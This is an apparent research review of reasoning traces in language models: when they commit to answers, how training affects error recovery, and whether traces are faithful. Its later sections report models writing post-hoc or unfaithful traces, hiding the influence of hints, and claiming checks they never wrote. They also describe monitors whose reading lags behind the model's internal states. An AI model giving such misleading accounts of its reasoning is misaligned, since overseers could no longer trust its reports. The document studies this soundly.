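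The answer format can also make the measured commitment come later than the model's actual choice. In one published example, GPT-OSS-20B is asked which of four planets is densest. The question labels the planets a to d, then assigns them to options A to D in a different order. The model concludes that planet c is the densest and only later works out that this is option D. A forced answer between those two points could be wrong even though the model had already chosen the right planet.

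Forcing an answer can even make a model appear to change its mind. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell at the very end of its traces because of formatting, not faulty reasoning. In 27% of its traces, the model used formatting that puts the answer in a box, which pushed the measured choice towards option A.

Some tasks seem to produce late commitment. In *AbductionBench*, where models look for the best explanation of some observations, they typically settled on a hypothesis in the last fifth of the trace. An explanation has to be weighed against all the observations, whereas a single insight may make the answer to a geometry problem obvious.

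### One model under both measures

GPT-OSS-20B appears in both the candidate-answer study and the boundary study, so the results can be roughly compared. The token counts from Kang and colleagues imply that it stated its first candidate answer 73% of the way through the trace on MATH-500 and 83% on the 2025 AIME. Scalena and colleagues placed its boundary at 43% to 68%. The studies used different traces and filters, but the model seems able to give its final answer well before it writes any answer down, so dating commitment from the first written answer probably places it too late.

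The measures agree much better once the model has stated an answer. When Kang and colleagues cut traces at a candidate answer and asked for a final answer, the two differed in fewer than 0.5% of traces. They had selected traces that repeated the right answer many times, so agreement may be lower when a model writes down a number only to test it.

The two studies found different effects of difficulty. Models stated their first candidate answer later on harder sets of problems, whereas the position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. A model might reach a confident guess just as early on a hard problem but do more work before writing it down. The results could also differ because the boundary study excluded problems that the model could answer without reasoning.

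Other studies date commitment from the point where the model's answer first matches its final answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after this point, and it classed those tokens as redundant. But the answer can still change after the first match. In the earlier shirt trace, where the forced answers were 50, 48, 48, 50 and 50, this method counts everything after the first sentence as redundant, including the text that brought the model back from 48 to 50.

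### Wrong answers that settle early

*The Image Still Has a Say* used forced answers to study errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about pictures, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of the errors, the model committed prematurely, meaning that the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint of the trace and kept it to the end. In the rest, the wrong option settled later. The study gives no comparable figure for correct answers, which may settle just as early.

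The lead was also small. Before any reasoning, the correct option averaged 0.285 and the wrong one 0.268. A quarter of the way through the trace, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. That lead is probably too small to count as a firm commitment, but the rest of the trace didn't reverse it.

The picture still supported the right answer at the end of the trace. Compared with a blank, blurred or unrelated picture, the real one raised the correct option's score by 0.074 and the wrong option's by only 0.015. The written reasoning had evidently outweighed the picture. Shifting some of the model's attention from the text about its chosen answer to relevant parts of the picture, without changing the trace, corrected 7% to 18% of the wrong answers. It also made 1% to 3% of the right answers wrong.

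Ballon and colleagues tested whether stronger models could recover from another model's wrong reasoning. They took partial traces that led the first model to a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond when it was forced to answer, and gave them to a second, usually stronger model. When the second model could continue reasoning, it reached the right answer in 43% to 68% of cases after reading the first fifth of the trace, and in 26% to 50% after reading four fifths. When it had to answer immediately, it was right in 21% to 34% of cases after one fifth and 16% to 25% after four fifths.

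The decline suggests that a long wrong argument is harder to recover from than a short one. But some of the decline must come from selection, because a question that the first model still gets wrong after four fifths of its trace is more likely to be hard for any model.

Confidence did little to help identify these cases. It rose along the trace for both right and wrong answers, and by the end most models were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

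### The answer before any reasoning

A forced answer at the start of a trace shows the model's first impression of the problem. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 64 such answers per question from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, and compared them with the answer each model gave after reasoning.

The models' immediate answers were often wrong, but the models usually abandoned them. When DeepSeek-R1 counted letters in words, its most common immediate answer was right for 55.8% of questions, compared with 99.2% after reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the three models' most common immediate answers were right at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 63% to 77% after reasoning.

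Models wrote more when they abandoned a first impression. Dang and colleagues split each set of questions in half by how far the models' first impressions were from their reasoned answers. Traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half where the two differed more. Harder questions could cause both the larger difference and the longer traces, but the models took about equally long to reach their first reasoned answer in both halves. Most of the extra text came afterwards, as they kept questioning that answer.

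In one test of the cause, the researchers deleted the question as soon as the R1-Distill model had reached an answer. From that point, the model wrote 31% to 54% less text than it otherwise would have. Its accuracy on letter counting changed by less than a point, and it solved one more of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and three more of the 30 from 2025. But deleting the question also left the model with nothing to check its answer against, so the missing first impression can't be the only reason the traces were shorter.

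In another experiment, Dang and colleagues changed the model's first impression by training it on 50 rewordings of a false answer to a letter-counting question, then asked it that question. Compared with training on false answers to other questions, this made the traces 28% longer and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%, so the model still answered most of the questions correctly. On questions where its first impressions had been poor, training on the true answer made the traces 31% shorter and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. The first impression therefore affects both the length of the reasoning and its result.

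### Right answers that models abandon

Revision can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ballon and colleagues compared answers given without a trace to answers given with the full trace, and found that 7% to 11% of answers on GPQA Diamond and 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro went from right to wrong.

Many of these were probably lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If a model gets 36% right without reasoning by knowing some answers and guessing the rest, it knows about 15% of the answers and guesses another 21% correctly. Losing a third to a half of those correct guesses would account for all of the 7% to 11%. With ten options, fewer guesses are correct, which fits the lower figures on MMLU-Pro.

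Zhou and colleagues measured the loss more directly by restarting traces from the first point where the answer was right. They forced an answer every 512 tokens in the R1-Distill model's MATH-500 traces and found 379 traces with a right answer within the first 2,048 tokens. They then sampled four continuations from that point in each trace. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. For 348 of the 379 traces, all four continuations ended in the right answer.

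The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace later failed, only 48% of new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98% at the other points. In a larger sample of 2,936 traces, 3.4% had a right answer early and a wrong one at the end, and ten of the 367 problems accounted for 40% of these cases. A right answer can therefore be easily lost on particular problems, perhaps because the model found it by luck or through reasoning it readily abandons.

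Even stopping each trace at its best point, chosen using the correct answers, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

This can be consistent with the common finding that accuracy falls in long traces, because that decline can occur without any answer getting worse. Suppose three of four traces currently have the right answer. If two of the right ones finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%. In the smaller model's data, the accuracy of unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same traces over each interval, accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points. Removing the finished traces, which were more often right, lowered the average by 16.8 points.

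Abandoned correct answers look much more common in studies that start from failed traces. In *ARBOR* (2026), between a sixth and a third of failed traces contained a complete correct solution that the model had abandoned. This is compatible with a low overall rate. If 23% of all traces fail and 3.4% lose a right answer, the losses make up about 15% of failures. In *ARBOR*, most traces in which the model left a correct solution to try something else still ended in the right answer.

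Models may find it harder to abandon a wrong first belief on visual tasks. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and had Claude Opus 5.5 label the reasoning. When a model started with a wrong belief about the puzzle and later worked out the correct solution, it usually went back to the first belief, often citing details that weren't in the screenshot.

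## Training models to recover

A low recovery rate could come from a model's architecture or from what the model has learned, and testing a finished model can't show which. A transformer keeps the states of a wrong step for as long as that step stays in the prefix, so the error might persist however the model is trained. Training experiments can test this because they change a model's weights but not its architecture. If the same model recovers more often after different training, its architecture alone didn't determine the earlier rate.

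### Why polished solutions teach little correction

Supervised fine-tuning makes each token of an example text more probable, given the text before it. In a polished solution, the text before each step is always correct. A model trained on the correct solution to the shirt problem learns what follows "the sale price is 80% of the original price", but it gets no example of how to continue after writing the mistaken line "40 × 1.2 = 48".

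*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* describes the same problem in self-driving cars. Engineers trained a driving system only on correct trajectories, and it drifted on a real road until it straddled the lane boundary. They fixed this by artificially shifting the camera's view during training and teaching the system to steer back.

Reinforcement learning on final answers avoids the gap because it trains the model on its own attempts, mistakes included. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the shirt problem. Four divide by 0.8 immediately, two write 48 and then correct it, and ten end at 48. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on how the reward for the final answer compares with the group's average. It therefore reinforces the two corrected attempts as strongly as the four that were right from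 the start.

But the reward also reinforces the wrong line that each recovery began with, and it reinforces solutions without mistakes more in total. The model can earn more reward by making fewer mistakes, without getting better at repairing them. This fits Kang and colleagues' results, in which reinforcement learning mostly improved first answers.

### SCoRe

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind encountered this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered a mathematics problem, read an instruction warning that "there might be an error in the solution above", and answered again. It did worse the second time, so they first tried fine-tuning it on its own revisions. One training set kept only successful revisions, and another paired wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts. They eventually developed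 a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
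| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

When fine-tuning helped, it did so mainly by teaching the model not to change its answers. As training on the paired answers continued, the model got better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own.

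Plain reinforcement learning on the second answer removed that mismatch, but the model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow. Improving a poor first answer and repeating a good one earn the same reward, and Kumar and colleagues argue that nothing in the training favours improving the answer over repeating it.

SCoRe has two stages to prevent this. In the first, the model earns reward for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both answers count, and the second carries a bonus of

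α · (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fixing an answer earns α, spoiling one costs α, and repeating one earns nothing extra. Without the first stage, the gain from review fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

In the paper's headline result, SCoRe improved the effect of revision on math accuracy by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Changing fewer right answers to wrong ones accounted for 14.4 of those points, and correcting more wrong answers for only 1.2, so on mathematics SCoRe mostly taught the model when not to revise. On a set of programming problems, the improvement came mainly from correcting more wrong answers, with the share of problems that went from wrong to right rising from 7.9% to 15.2%.

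The revisions also improved accuracy more than extra attempts did. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 attempts, each followed by a revision, raised it by 10.5.

### The "aha moment"

SCoRe's model revises because it is instructed to. R1-Zero appeared to have learned to revise without an instruction or a bonus. In a published example, an intermediate version is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it stops and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the start of the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training and takes it as a sign that the model developed reflection by itself.

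Some of the increase in "wait" may simply be due to longer responses. The word became much more common after about step 8,000 of the training. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, 500 mathematics questions. The base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero produced such passages more often, but they didn't necessarily make its answers more accurate.

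Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in GRPO that could lengthen traces without improving them. The algorithm divides the credit for an attempt by its length. If two wrong attempts each get a penalty of 1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a 100-token attempt but 0.001 for a 1,000-token attempt. Training therefore discourages long wrong attempts less than short ones. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division.

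Other training runs showed a gradual change. In *Logic-RL* (2025), reflective words such as "check" and "verify" became more common without a sudden jump. *SRPO* (2025) also reports a gradual increase in reflection and backtracking, but still attributes it to reinforcement learning.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough search for the origin of "wait". It covers 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly used the word. The training raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still hardly used "wait". After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 such base models adopted it. In OLMo-3, whose developers published every stage of its training, "wait" appeared when they added reasoning traces to the data. Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens.

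Reinforcement learning usually makes a model write "wait" more often if it already uses the word, but not always. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" and then trained it with their own version of GRPO. During that training, the model stopped writing the word, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

The word "wait" is a poor guide to revision, so none of this settles whether reinforcement learning improves recovery. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of strategy instead of single words. They trained Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4o judge over a million traces from successive stages of training. About 6.3% contained a change of strategy. The share didn't grow with training, and traces with a change were usually less accurate than the rest.

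Harder problems could cause both the changes and the errors. The training was also mild. The smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, so there was little improvement that new habits could account for. Prompting the models to reconsider when they were uncertain did raise accuracy on MATH-500, by 8.4 points.

Kou and colleagues found better evidence of a change in behaviour by planting errors. They gave OLMo-3 the opening of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error at the end, and checked whether the model wrote "wait" in its next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the rate rose from 47.1% to 73.7% for openings with an error and from 19.9% to 25.4% for correct ones. The model had become more inclined to write "wait" in general, but also better at telling errors from correct steps.

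### Training on artificial errors

If polished solutions lack errors, an obvious remedy is to add some. *Synthetic Error Injection* tried this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. Four fifths of the training solutions were correct. In the rest, a program replaced between one and four steps with a sequence of three:

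1. a wrong version of the step
2. the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the correct step

The models learned to predict the second and third items but not the first, so the training didn't directly teach them to make the errors.

Accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication compared with models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for the Qwen and Llama models and not at all for Gemma.

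The researchers then cut solutions right after their first error and let the trained models continue. Some errors were inserted by the program, while others were real errors made by the models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of the program's errors but only 8% of the real ones. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of the program's errors and 20% of the real ones. Qwen did better on multiplication, where it recognised 78% of the real errors, but it corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it wrote the same wrong result again.

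The training errors were realistic, but they appeared in the wrong places. To test whether they were realistic, the researchers collected 100 real multiplication errors per model and had the program generate 10,000 candidate errors at each of the same points. Between 95% and 99% of the real errors were among the candidates, digit for digit.

The program inserted errors at random places, so most of them were in steps that the model would have got right. A model can detect such an error because the written result differs from the one it would have predicted. When the model makes the error itself, the written result matches its prediction, so it is likely to produce the same result if asked to redo the step. This would explain the repetitions. In the shirt problem, a model that can compute 40 × 1.2 will easily detect an inserted 58, but if its method is to add the 20% back, it has no mismatch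 to detect when the written result is 48.

The test was strict because it counted a correction only if it came immediately after the error. The errors also came from a closely related model rather than the tested model itself. The study didn't train any model by reinforcement learning, so its only evidence for training on a model's own errors is that a substitute failed. Imitation can work better when the examples contain genuine corrections. For example, after Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning traces, the model corrected far more errors in its own replies.

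### Starting from the model's own failures

Reinforcement learning gives a model its own errors to practise on, but a good model makes few of them on familiar problems. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) gets around this by starting attempts in the middle of a failure. The researchers used the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and 7,500 mathematics problems:

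1. They sampled 128 attempts at each problem and kept the 2,147 problems that the model solved between 121 and 127 times.
2. For each of these, they took one failed trace and cut it at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
3. They sampled 32 continuations from each cut and chose the opening from which the model succeeded closest to half the time.
4. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on the question followed by that opening, with a reward for a right final answer.

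During training, the model has to reach the right answer from an opening that previously led it to a wrong one. After training, it starts from the question alone, and no outside program has to detect errors or restart traces.

The target of one half follows from how the algorithm assigns credit. Suppose attempts succeed with probability p, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In Dr. GRPO, which the researchers used, an attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average. A right attempt gets 1 − p and a wrong one gets −p. Right attempts make up a share p of the group, so together they push the model with a strength of

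p · (1 − p)

If a share p of attempts are correct, the remaining 1 − p are wrong. Together, the wrong attempts push the model away from what they contain, as strongly as the correct attempts push in the opposite direction. The strength of each push, p(1 − p), is also the variance of the reward. It equals ¼ − (p − ½)², so it is largest at p = ½.

For a problem that the model solves 127 times out of 128, the variance of the pass/fail outcome is 0.0078. For a problem it solves half the time, the variance is 0.25, about 32 times as much. With 16 attempts per problem, as in this training, about 88% of the groups for the easier problem would contain no failures. Every attempt in those groups matches the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them.

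The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 40.6% |
| Ordinary training on all 7,500 problems | 40.9% |
| Ordinary training on the 2,147 problems | 40.7% |
| The 2,147 problems with failed openings | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

Ordinary training had almost stopped improving accuracy, but training on the same problems with failed openings added 3.9 points. Aiming for a success rate of 25% or 75% gave 44.2% and 43.9%, and cutting every failed trace in the middle gave 44.3%, so the exact target matters little. Accuracy eventually levelled off, but training on new failures from the improved model raised it to 45.0%.

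New problems of medium difficulty worked almost as well, and equally well once the researchers allowed longer attempts (44.4%), so the higher score alone doesn't show that the model had learned to recover. To test for recovery, they had each model continue from openings of its own right and wrong traces on the same 131 questions. These are the success rates when the opening was 30% of the trace.

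| Training | No opening | Opening of a wrong trace | Opening of a right trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| The 2,147 problems, ordinary training | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed openings, chosen for 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failed openings, cut in the middle | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

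All the models did worse as the wrong openings grew longer, but the two trained on failed openings declined much more slowly. The model trained on medium-difficulty problems had nearly the same accuracy as those two when starting from scratch, yet it lost 16.9 points after a wrong opening, while they lost 6.5 and 3.3. Accuracy and recovery can evidently change separately, even in models with the same architecture.

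One weakness is that each model continued from the openings of its own failed traces. If training on failed openings made the remaining mistakes come later, the first 30% of a failed trace would contain fewer mistakes to recover from. Giving every model the same wrong openings would rule this out.

### Persistence against revision

Training improved recovery but reduced how much the model gained from correct openings. At 30% of the trace, a correct opening added 20.0 points for the original model and 12.1 for the model trained on openings chosen for 50% success. The researchers describe this as a mild tendency to diverge from correct early reasoning.

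Part of that cost is arithmetic. Suppose a model solves a question with probability p. Let R be its success rate when it continues from the openings of its right traces, and W its success rate from the openings of its wrong ones. If all the openings have the same number of tokens, then

p = p·R + (1 − p)·W

because continuing from a randomly chosen opening is no different from writing a whole trace. At p = 50%, R and W must add up to 100%. If W rises from 35% to 45% and p stays the same, R has to fall from 65% to 55%. Both changes express a single fact, that the result depends less on how the trace began. The study cut traces at percentages of their length, so the equation holds only roughly for its figures, but a lower R doesn't by itself mean that the model reasons worse. It would matter more if someone else supplied the opening, for example when one agent continues the sound work of another.

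Doubt also involves a trade-off, as Theron found, because it helps a model correct some wrong answers but puts some right ones at risk. Training can make a model revise more readily everywhere, or it can make the model better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Only the second is a clear improvement. OLMo-3's training did some of both. If 5% of its steps were wrong, its "wait" rates after reinforcement learning would flag about 4 wrong steps and 24 correct ones in every 100.

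A false alarm may add only a few tokens if the check confirms the step. But repeated checks lengthen the trace, and some reach the wrong conclusion. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often returns to formulations of a problem that it has already examined, which they call rumination. They also found that accuracy on each problem is highest within a certain range of trace lengths and substantially lower for longer traces, though some of those traces are probably long because the model had already made a mistake.

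Whether training should make a model more or less persistent depends on the model's existing fault. Gemini 1.5 Flash had abandoned 30% of its correct answers when reviewing them, and SCoRe made it more persistent. The R1-Distill model had too often continued from bad openings, and failure-prefix training made it less persistent. Both models became more accurate. Either method could easily make a model with the opposite fault worse.

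### From small models to frontier systems

The failure-prefix results come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained and tested only on mathematics. The researchers acknowledge both limits and note that the method is meant for frontier models, which solve far more problems nearly every time.

The variance argument should carry over to frontier models, since it holds for any model that earns a reward of 0 or 1, but the size of the gain may not. A frontier model's rare failures on easy problems could come from mistakes late in the reasoning rather than early wrong commitments. Training from the openings of those traces would then teach it little about abandoning a bad approach. Finding failures also takes more sampling as they get rarer. Even for this small model, identifying the problems took 3.3 billion tokens and choosing the openings took 1.9 billion, although the researchers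 estimate that shortcuts could reduce the total to about 0.75 billion.

The other training experiments leave a similar gap. The experiments with artificial errors used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Kou and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs used models of up to 32 billion. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, and training on final answers raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that the general approach works at scale, but DeepSeek-AI reported accuracy, length and word counts, not how often the model recovered from a given wrong opening before and after training.

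## What a reasoning trace can be trusted to record

Training can make a model write "wait" more often without making it recover more often, and the reverse also happens. So a written correction does not prove that the model changed its answer for the stated reason. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

Suppose a trace for the shirt problem first gives $48 and later contains the line "Check: 48 × 0.8 = 38.40, but the price should be 40, so the answer is $50." A reader could draw three conclusions from it:

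- The answer depends on the text. Without the check, the model would have answered $48.
- The text reflects the computation. The model moved to $50 because 38.40 isn't 40.
- The text shows when the model changed its mind. Its answer was $48 before the check and $50 after it.

Evidence that a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace doesn't show that the trace reports the model's computation. When experimenters plant a wrong number and the model carries it through to a wrong answer, the answer depends on the text. But the model didn't compute that number, so the experiment can't show whether a trace the model wrote by itself would report its computation. Jia and Mu make this distinction and claim only that the text affects the answer.

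A trace can also be accurate even when the model doesn't need it. A model might add 3 and 5 in its layers, write "3 + 5 = 8", and still use 8 after an experimenter changes the written result to 12. This shows only that the model could do without the original line, which reported the sum correctly. Jia and Mu therefore go too far when they conclude from such cases that on easy tasks "the trace carries no signal".

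Lanham and colleagues similarly distinguish unfaithful reasoning from post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is already fixed. They test for post-hoc reasoning with forced answers, and point out that it can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives evidence that the two differ. Answers most often stayed the same with and without a trace when the model strongly favoured an answer from the start, while unfaithful traces were more common when its preference was weak.

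### Right answers after uncorrected errors

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* contains the clearest cases of a correction missing from the trace. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers started the thinking section of a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model with the false sum 3 + 4 = 6. The model went on to calculate that 10 eggs were left and that Janet makes $20. Then it closed the thinking section and wrote a final solution with 3 + 4 = 7, nine eggs and the correct answer, $18.

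This was the usual outcome for the three R1-Distill models tested. On school arithmetic (GSM8K), between 55% and 78% of their altered traces ended in a wrong conclusion followed by a right final answer. The models corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on the harder MATH-500. How often a recovery appears in the trace therefore depends heavily on the model.

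The researchers tested two alternative explanations. The models might have memorised the answers to public benchmark problems, so the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and settings. Or the models might have ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question, so the researchers removed the question in one condition and made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. The table gives the share of GSM8K cases in which the trace reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right.

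| Model | Original test | New problems | Question removed | Answer told to use the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% |

Memorisation can't explain these results, since the models recovered on the new problems too. The evidence that they didn't simply solve the problem again is weaker, because in the published example with the question removed, the corrupted trace still contains the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for baking and the price of $2. A model could take those numbers from the trace, ignore the false sum and redo the calculation. This would be a silent bypass, which wouldn't require the model to have detected the error.

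The researchers argue that the models detect the error. They averaged the internal states over the final answer in runs that recovered, subtracted the same average for ordinary runs, and called the difference a critique vector. This vector affects recovery, since adding it to Qwen3-4B's states raised accuracy on the altered GSM8K problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

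It's less clear whether the vector represents a hidden awareness of the error. A classifier trained on the same contrast labelled 64% to 68% of the runs that failed to recover as recovered. The researchers compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, but a classifier that detected only recovery should have labelled almost none of them that way. It was probably detecting the planted error in part. A second classifier, trained only on altered runs, separated recoveries from failures well, but it also used states from the final answer, where a model that recovers is already writing a sum that contradicts its trace.

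Adding "Wait" after the planted error moved many corrections into the trace. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of uncorrected traces with right answers fell from 74% to 30%. In the published example, however, the model wrote that something didn't seem right, checked the calculation using the same wrong 6, and confirmed the wrong answer of $20. It then gave the correct answer, $18, so someone reading only the thinking section would have thought it got the problem wrong.

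In unaltered traces, a wrong conclusion preceded a right final answer in at most 1.9% of problems, but most unaltered traces contained no wrong conclusion. Among those that did, between 0% and 11% still reached the right answer, depending on the model and the problem set. This is still far below the recovery rate for planted errors, probably because a false sum like 3 + 4 = 6 is easier to fix than a misunderstanding of the problem.

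### Arguments for an answer already chosen

Models can also effectively choose an answer first and then write a trace that argues for it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes such a trace from a chain of steps that looks coherent but has no real connection to the question or the answer, though both can read smoothly.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues worded prompts to push models towards particular answers. The models shifted towards those answers without mentioning the influence in their explanations. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) later found the same omission in reasoning models when they put hints to the answer in their prompts. According to Jia and Mu's summary, the models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

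In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour using ordinary questions instead of prompts built to mislead. They asked models to compare two things, then swapped the two and asked again. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes.

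Gemini answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, and the published trace reaches that answer through correct reasoning about hemispheres. Gemini also answered "no" to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts, and the reason given in the published trace is that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Either trace could pass as an honest attempt on its own, so a reader would notice the problem only by comparing the two.

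The full test used 4,834 such pairs, with ten attempts at each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on that whole type of question, and its errors had to match that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
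| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The reasoning models did best, but part of Claude's near-perfect score comes from declining to answer. With 1,024 tokens of thinking, it gave at least one "unknown" response to 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5%, and it had slightly more unfaithful pairs. For some questions, the longer traces ended with invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no". These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

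Swapping the two things might also change which facts a model recalls, so the trace could be an accurate record of reasoning from misremembered facts. In the typical model, about half the unfaithful pairs showed only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, and faulty recall could explain many of those. In another 18%, the model used the same facts both times but changed the argument, as Gemini did with the river, which faulty recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the lean towards "yes" or "no" in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. They describe their measure as behavioural and acknowledge that a model could pass it and still compute its answers differently from the way its traces describe.

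They found a different kind of smooth argument in problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for students. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running without thinking, tried one example for n = 2, which didn't work, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though it had written no such examination. Its answer, n = 1, is correct.

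When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate session, it labeled the deduction invalid, much as GPT-4 had identified its own claims as false in Zhang's experiment. The model's answer to the Putnam problem was correct, so checking answers alone would not have revealed the missing proof. Reasoning models took fewer such shortcuts than non-reasoning models from the same developers.

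Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a trace is more useful for discounting an answer than for certifying one, which seems right. If a step is invalid, the written argument doesn't support the answer, whatever happened inside the model. A valid argument is useful because anyone can check it, but it doesn't show how the model reached the answer.

### Answers that appear in the text late

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how long a model keeps writing before a reader could tell which answer it favours. It tests DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions and compares three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace: probing the model's internal states, forcing the model to answer at that point, and using a monitor. The monitor is a separate language model that reads the text so far and reports which answer, if any, the text has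 indicated.

On MMLU exam questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the monitor could. On the harder GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured this contrast by comparing how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, they differed by 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so its text lagged behind its internal states even on hard questions.

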